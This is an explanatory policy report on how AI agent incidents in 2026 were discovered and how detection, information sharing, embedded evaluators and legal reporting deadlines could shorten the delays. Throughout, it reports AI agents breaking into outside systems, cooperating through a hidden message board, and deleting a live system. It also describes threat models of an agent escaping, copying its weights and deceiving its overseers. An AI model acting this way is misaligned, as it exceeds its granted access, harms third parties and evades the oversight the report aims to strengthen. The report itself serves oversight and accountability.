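| Victim | Logins, commands and downloads on its own machines | Which model is behind them and who runs it | Hugging Face noticed its intruder; Services Australia didn't |
| Cloud provider | Billing, machine use and outgoing connections | Why a customer runs a program | Agents used a program on Modal as their base in July |
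| Network provider | Which addresses connect, when, and how much data passes | The content of encrypted traffic | No known discovery |
| Software registry | Uploaded code and the account that uploaded it | The person or model behind the account | PyPI removed Mythos 5's program after about an hour |
| Security firm | The same malware or address at several clients | Networks that don't use its products | One firm's scanner ran Mythos 5's program and lost credentials to it |
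| National cyber agency | Government networks and whatever companies report | Private networks whose owners report nothing | No known discovery |
| AI security institute | Models that it tests | What developers do with the same models in-house | The UK institute reported Mythos 5's actions during its own test |
| Independent researcher | Public posts, files and accounts | Private logs | Researchers found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki |

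The outsiders that noticed fastest in these cases, PyPI and Hugging Face, ran the systems the agents were using. An independent researcher identified the May probing of Hugging Face about four months later.

### Looking for loss of control in public data

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) make a detailed proposal for outside detection. They asked whether open-source intelligence, the systematic collection and analysis of publicly available information, could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts.

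They describe two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers resources. In their example, the agent expects its developer to modify it after an upcoming evaluation. It requests extra computing power under plausible pretexts, copies its own weights to outside servers, and pays for more machines with cryptocurrency earned by reporting software flaws.

In the second, institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent pursues its target further than anyone intended. A defence ministry's logistics agent might reroute supplies to improve efficiency and give explanations that satisfy its overseers, only for front-line units to run short during fighting months later. A tool that looks for intruders would find nothing, because nobody has broken in.

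Bollinger and colleagues propose 12 traces that analysts could look for. They rate how feasible each one is to detect and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post, showing deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High | Both |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High | Both |
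| Traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High | Power-seeking |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Institutional |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Power-seeking |
| Odd shifts in procurement, budgets or regulatory filings | High | Medium | Institutional |
| Activity and leaked keys in public code | High | Medium | Both |
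| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Both |
| Weak security at companies supplying agents | Medium | Medium | Institutional |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Power-seeking |
| Strange sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | Power-seeking |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Both |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already tried the first of these. It collected more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations and found 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though some of the rise could reflect more people using agents and posting about them. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these incidents are oddities in what models wrote, not evidence of agents operating independently in the world.

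The third trace is the network traffic between an agent and the model that does its reasoning. The most capable models need expensive hardware, so most agents send each step to a provider's data centre. A network operator can see these connections without reading their contents. One interviewee called monitoring them "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary software developers produce the same traffic all day, so only unusual volumes or times would stand out. Another interviewee thought it would be futile to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces.

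Bollinger and colleagues recommend concentrating on institutional compromise for now, because current systems already have the abilities it requires. They cite an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They think a power-seeking agent would need abilities that no system had fully demonstrated.

Bollinger and colleagues also consider institutional compromise harder to see from outside, which complicates this advice. Such compromise takes place within systems the agent may use, and the strongest evidence stays inside the organisation. Procurement records and budgets may reveal a gradual drift, but often long after the decisions. The July attack also didn't fully match either model. OpenAI had given its agents legitimate access to a package server, and the agents then took over machines elsewhere.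 Bollinger and colleagues describe such a transition, but cite assessments that deployed systems couldn't yet make it on their own.

Nobody has tested the 12 traces together. The ratings are based on interviews and published work, and only three experts assessed the behavioural signs. The paper, dated 23 June 2026, states that no confirmed incident existed to test the methods against. By then, Claude had broken into other people's systems in January and April, Gemini had reportedly done so in May, and OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal five days earlier.

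Those incidents could now serve as a test. The traffic signal would probably have missed OpenAI's July attack, because the models were running on their developer's own systems and didn't need to contact a public AI service. Public monitoring looks better suited to the German wiki, where agents identified themselves in thousands of open posts.

### Keeping and sharing the records

Bollinger and colleagues note that British law already requires internet providers to keep records for a year. They suggest finding out whether researchers could lawfully analyse anonymised totals of AI-related traffic, to test whether the signal is useful before anyone drafts new legislation. A year would have been long enough for the 2026 incidents with known dates, which went undiscovered for up to about eight months. But anonymised totals could at best show an unusual surge, and a single agent among millions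 of legitimate users wouldn't cause one.

They favour voluntary exchanges for cloud and AI providers, like those financial firms use to share signs of fraud without revealing proprietary data. They think compulsory disclosure is unlikely to succeed politically. Yet elsewhere they call for compulsory incident reports, and one of their interviewees considered voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would realistically work. The financial exchanges took years to build, so even a successful voluntary scheme would start slowly.

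They also propose an international monitoring body with about $50 million for its first two or three years and no money from AI companies. Government AI institutes would help it get access to private data. But these institutes can't force a developer to cooperate, and the British one tests models before release only because companies let it.

### Finding out that two incidents are one

Separate organisations can learn that they face the same event by comparing indicators, the traces an intruder leaves. A network address is a fairly weak indicator, because many customers of a cloud company may use it in turn. It becomes stronger if both organisations saw it within the same hour. A long secret key is close to conclusive, because two intruders are very unlikely to hold the same one by chance.

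Two companies can check whether they have found the same malicious program without sending it to each other. Each uses software to reduce its file to a short string called a hash, and they compare the hashes. Identical files always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. The companies can compare long random keys in the same way, without revealing them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match on 20 July through stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name.

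Two organisations are more likely to find a match if each finds and shares more indicators. If an incident leaves 20 indicators and each organisation finds and shares five at random, the chance that they have at least one in common is 81 per cent. If each shares only two, the chance falls to 19 per cent. In practice it may be higher, because both tend to find the conspicuous traces, or lower, because each sees a different part of the attack.

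Agents may make file fingerprints less useful. One of Bollinger's interviewees said that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each job, so two victims of the same agent may find no files in common. Addresses and stolen credentials can still match. Analysts can connect sites that one agent set up by searching public records of the addresses each site has used and the security certificates it has received. Bollinger and colleagues also want a shared database of agents' habits, such as a preferred cloud provider. One suggested habit, misplaced emojis in system health checks, is based on a single anecdote.

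### Nowhere obvious to send a report

Sharing carries a legal risk, because a company that describes its agents' behaviour to others may be supplying evidence against itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Developers also worry about trade secrets. Security teams often don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it, so they may hold evidence of an agent without knowing it.

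People who want to report something have no agreed place to send it. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an inbox for tips from the public. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security and two other federal bodies were to set it up. In February 2026 an official at CISA called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It is unclear whether the centre has opened since.

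A private association announced in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025) that it had launched its own AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argued against building a new body in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Members of existing centres already know whom to call, but a developer and the victim of its agent may belong to different centres.

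Two US government schemes cover part of the need. A playbook from CISA (2025) explains how AI developers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced in July, collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. It had already begun receiving reports, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A report of the flaw in OpenAI's package server would fit there, but it is less clear that a report of agents cooperating to exploit it would.

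### Models that nobody outside can watch

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor and ban its users, but nobody can take back an openly released model that people have already copied. According to Bollinger and colleagues, an agent running on a private machine leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. When it browses the web, it looks like a person using the same computer. The only sign that anything happened may be a complaint from someone it dealt with.

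One study examined 8,608 collections of open models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The modified models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for the originals. Several interviewees were less worried, because models that fit on home computers reasoned poorly. The most capable models need at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, which most people would have to rent. A cloud company would then know who was paying, though it might not know what the model was doing. This protection weakens as smaller models improve.

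When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders see nothing until the harm spreads beyond the company. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that agents had taken control of its package server on 26 June. If an agent sabotaged its developer's own research, it might never harm an outsider who could report it. Leaks occasionally help, but no one can plan to detect an incident that way. In March 2026 outsiders learned of Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview from files the company had left unsecured.

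### Evaluators inside the company

One remedy is to have outsiders work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

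Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

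The arrangement with METR goes further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six may publish findings about incidents without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the company cut too much. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom, since others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

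OpenAI had tried a smaller version before the pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the internal monitoring system meant to catch the next incident. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. The public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

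On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

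Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

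Access to staff can help outside evaluators detect an incident earlier. Some OpenAI employees saw the agents' message board in May, long before the company's leaders understood it, and an evaluator who could talk freely to them might have heard about it then. But employees may hesitate to speak. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

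Most of the work announced at OpenAI would show whether the company is likely to notice an incident, but that is different from noticing one before the company does. Goodfire comes closest to live detection because it will help monitor training runs, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

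## Do legal reporting deadlines shorten the delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give evaluators access and negotiated the terms themselves. A law can instead require a developer to report an incident within a fixed time. Most such deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they limit how long it can wait to report but don't apply while the incident remains undetected.

### The reporting clocks

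The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps run a power grid or select job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting under Article 55. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

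The last two rows of the table list rules on ordinary cyberattacks for comparison. The EU's NIS2 directive and CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure, require the organisation under attack to report.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | Who must be told | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | The national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
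| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed |
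| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Yes |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| NIS2 | 24 hours for a first warning; 72 hours for a fuller report | The affected organisation becomes aware | The national cybersecurity response team or authority | Yes, through national laws |
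| CIRCIA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | The affected organisation reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays | CISA | Unclear; depends on CISA's final rule |

The Article 73 deadlines come from the current legal text (European Commission, *Article 73*), and the California deadlines come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates for the reporting duty in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The duty in *Article 55* has applied since August 2025, but fines on the developers it covers were delayed for another year by *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates.

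Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited a month because it wanted more facts. Article 73 addresses this cause of delay by allowing a provider to send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and the 15-day deadline is the outer limit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, even an indirect causal link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance. Another firm, Freshfields, explains that if a business using the system gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to that business.

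But the Omnibus, a European Union amendment, also adds a step between the report and the people who may need it. A developer that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If a developer with a representative in Ireland caused an incident in Spain, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland, but the paragraph that sets this rule doesn't require it to inform Spain.

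### The Medicare dates

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows when the email would have been due under three deadlines counted from 12 August, if a law had required OpenAI to warn the agency.

| Deadline | Latest date for the warning | Days since the break-in | Share of those days before OpenAI knew |
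|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 | 65% |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 | 78% |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | 95% |
| 24 hours | 13 August | 55 | 98% |

The strictest deadline would have brought the warning forward by 28 days, but the flaw would still have been open for almost eight weeks before anyone in Australia heard of it. If OpenAI had instead found the break-in within a day and then waited the same 29 days, the warning would have arrived 30 days after the break-in.

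A deadline would have made even less difference in the New South Wales parks case. OpenAI took between 91 and 120 days to discover the break-in, then two days to report it, which is within both the 15-day and 72-hour limits.

None of the laws would clearly have required a report about the Medicare break-in. Article 73 did not yet apply, and it covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. NIS2 and CIRCIA require the victim to report, but Services Australia falls under neither. Even if a similar law had covered the agency, the reporting period would have started only when the agency learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email.

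SB 53 was in force, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got around a website's access controls and hurt nobody. California's attorney general described 80 OpenAI incidents as showing a loss of control, but a loss of control is reportable under that heading only if it leads to death or injury. New York adopted the same definition, so the RAISE Act wouldn't have covered the Medicare case even if it had been in force.

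Article 55 comes closest to applying, because OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice and the duty was in force. But it is unclear whether a model still in training counts as on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own product has placed it on the market. An exemption for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. These rules still don't cover a model that the developer has not built into any product. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires grave harm, such as death or serious property damage, and an agent reading unpublished health statistics probably doesn't meet it.

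None of the AI rules in the table requires the developer to warn the victim. A report about Medicare would have gone to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, who would then have had to contact Australia. A channel between governments can pass on only what companies have already told one of them.

Fast reports can help other companies discover their own incidents. Anthropic started the search that exposed its first three break-ins two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A deadline that forced an earlier announcement might have led others to search earlier. But other companies have to see a report before they can act on it. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office that will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027, which is too slow to prompt companies to check their recent logs.

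### When a company counts as knowing

In a large company, some employees may know about an incident weeks before its leaders do. When agents broke into OpenAI's package server, on-call staff traced the activity on 27 June, but the company did not open a security incident until 5 July.

Suppose a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline had covered this break-in to OpenAI's own server. If the on-call staff's knowledge counted as the company's, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before data began to leak from Hugging Face. If the clock started on 5 July, it would have been due on 8 July. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July or 20 July respectively, both after the leak had begun. An early report would have helped only if the recipient had understood it better than OpenAI did.

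A broad definition of awareness can shorten the time between the first signal and recognition, which a deadline otherwise doesn't affect. CIRCIA's clock starts when an organisation "reasonably believes" that an incident occurred, so the organisation can't wait until it is certain. An earlier version of the RAISE Act similarly counted from when a developer learned facts that would support such a belief. But neither wording covers an incident that nobody at the company has seen.

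### Incidents that the definitions leave out

A developer that notices an incident may still conclude that it doesn't have to report it. Researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, working with the think tank The Future Society, designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) summarises their April 2026 preprint. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the criteria on ten incidents.

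An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates at once, without proof of harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
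5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Did it cause irreversible harm with effects across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident internationally, to issue an alert so that others can prepare, or to discard it.

| Outcome | Test incidents |
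|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage campaign run with Claude; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
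| Discard | Alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed use of AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, and the deepfake and psychological cases were harder to assess. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached the severity threshold of level 4 in any single category of harm, but both passed it once the assessors grouped many small harms together. The result therefore depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and they acknowledge that others might decide differently.

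From these tests and a comparison with existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that make a reporting system miss incidents.

The limitation most relevant to the break-ins of 2026 is the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. If the law requires a report only after an injury, the report comes too late to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. They regard SB 53's clause on deceptive models as the only current trigger in the two laws that doesn't require proof of harm. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches may be another exception.

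Laws can also miss harm when each incident is assessed separately. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI developers might have led OpenAI to consider the internet access in May, the server break-in in June and the July escape together.

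Some legal thresholds are too hard to test quickly. An on-call engineer can't easily determine whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is easy to measure but excludes most serious incidents. The EU's financial rules use intermediate thresholds, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or 100,000 affected clients.

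The ICML version, unlike Gomez and Machado's summary, separately lists the pattern of treating a continuous problem as a single event. For example, OpenAI says that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A problem like this has no clear start from which to measure a delay. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and reporting any unusual rise, as financial firms do with fraud losses.

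In this research, under-detection means that a rule fails to flag an incident someone has already described. All ten test cases were known before the assessors began, so the test can't show how long discovery would take. Gomez and colleagues considered using detection latency as a criterion but excluded it because it is a property of the monitoring, not the incident. That reasoning makes sense for deciding whether an incident is serious but is less convincing for deciding how urgently to act, because an agent that went unnoticed for two months has had more time to spread than one caught in an hour.

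### Triage and near misses

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed existing AI incident rules and databases and found no standard way to sort alerts or rate their severity, so two companies could give the same behaviour very different priorities. A shared scale might have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff had to decide how serious the message board was, but only if it covered agents cooperating without permission.

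Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers set targets for the average time to detection and face consequences, such as an outside audit, for missing them. Rules that silence repetitive alerts should be open to inspection and should never hide high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Companies also need reports from people, because automated monitors miss a lot. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

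A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation rules require investigators to examine serious near misses without assigning blame, and banks use near-miss data to estimate their risks. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires near-miss reports.

Near-miss reports could shorten later delays by showing other developers what to search for. An early June report that agents were leaving each other notes on a package server could have led another company to check its own server. But a broad duty to report would leave the regulator to sort through false positives. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records and found no incidents beyond the four it already knew about. A workable rule would have to be limited to a short list of events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment or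 gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it.

### The incentive not to look

For most kinds of AI incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence, and Gomez and colleagues argue that they also have the least incentive to report it. They see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. But if the duty to report begins only when a company knows about an incident, the company has a reason not to search its logs, because it may find something it has to report, with lawsuits and bad publicity to follow.

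A simple calculation shows when looking pays. Let L be what it costs a company to find and disclose an incident, p the chance that an outsider would otherwise expose it, and F an extra penalty for having failed to look. Not looking costs p × (L + F) on average, so looking is cheaper if

F > L × (1 − p) / p

If disclosure costs a company $10 million and outsiders expose one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident has to exceed $90 million to make reporting less expensive. If outsiders expose half, the penalty only has to exceed $10 million. Audits that raise the chance of exposure can therefore encourage reporting as effectively as much larger fines.

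SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if that penalty applied to a failure to look, a company facing a $10 million disclosure cost would have a financial reason to look only if the chance of exposure were above 91 per cent. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for many violations. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is $1.2 billion, which would be enough even if outsiders exposed only one incident in 100. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the fine encourages companies to look only if the law requires them to.

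The calculation also leaves out the company's own reasons to search. A developer that finds dangerous behavior in its model can correct it before something worse happens. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for searches of very large archives in 2026, apparently without any law requiring them to. This is good evidence that companies don't always prefer ignorance. But the largest searches began after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, when not looking would have been hard to defend.

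European regulators now have some power to make exposure more likely. For AI systems under its supervision, the AI Office can inspect company premises in the EU, question staff, appoint outside auditors, order a company to keep its data, and fine a company that gives it misleading information. These powers are less useful when an incident occurs in a training run whose records and engineers are in California.

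Employees can also expose what a company overlooks or hides. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. An OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May might not have thought it met that standard. Sidhu and colleagues checked 11 AI developers' published safety policies for internal escalation and whistleblowing channels. Four policies clearly described them, two were vague and five didn't mention them, though a company may have channels its policy leaves out.

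### Rules that act on discovery itself

The most direct remedy is a duty to monitor. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a monitoring plan after release, and the Commission must publish guidance on these plans by September 2027. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines also begin at deployment. But the break-ins of 2026 mostly happened before release, during training and testing. Neither the Act's requirement nor the guidelines would have covered the hacking tests in which OpenAI's monitors weren't running. To cover those incidents, a law would have to apply to any model that has tools and could reach other people's computers, whether or not the developer sells it.

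A minimum period for keeping logs would let a later search succeed, though it wouldn't make anyone read them. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. That would have been long enough for the Medicare case, which took 54 days to discover. It might not have been enough for Anthropic's January break-in, which took six to eight months to discover, or for the OpenAI model that uploaded its own source in October 2025, which went unnoticed for about seven months. A year would have covered all the cases with known dates, but longer storage costs more and increases the privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues also want logs to reveal any tampering.

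Regulators could also test detection directly. In a drill, an authorised team has an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as contacting a test address outside its sandbox, and measures how long the company takes to notice. The EU already requires some large financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years. One drill during OpenAI's hacking tests in June could have revealed the missing monitors, but it takes many more to show that monitoring works. A company would have to pass 29 independent drills in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of such events within an hour. Staff may also be more alert if they know a drill is coming.

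Regulators could at least use reporting forms to measure the delay. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's draft forms have separate fields for the date an incident started and the date it was detected. They propose that companies also state whether each date is known or estimated. If regulators published the intervals between the two dates, AI would have something like Mandiant's dwell-time series, though it would also omit incidents that nobody finds.

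The most ambitious change would count the deadline from when a company should have known about an incident. US health privacy rules already do this, treating a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If reasonable diligence had meant reviewing agents' logs every day, a 15-day deadline for OpenAI in the Medicare case would have run from around 19 June to 4 July. OpenAI couldn't have reported an incident it didn't know about, but the prospect of a penalty would have given it a reason to look for one.

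Courts would have to decide what a diligent company would have noticed, and in hindsight almost any log entry can look like an obvious warning. The rule could also discourage companies from searching their archives. A company that found a break-in from six months ago would already have missed the deadline, so reporting it would mean admitting a violation. Searches like these uncovered most of the 2026 incidents. To avoid punishing them, lawmakers could waive the penalty for companies that find an old incident themselves and report it within days, and keep it for companies whose incidents are first found by an outsider or an auditor.
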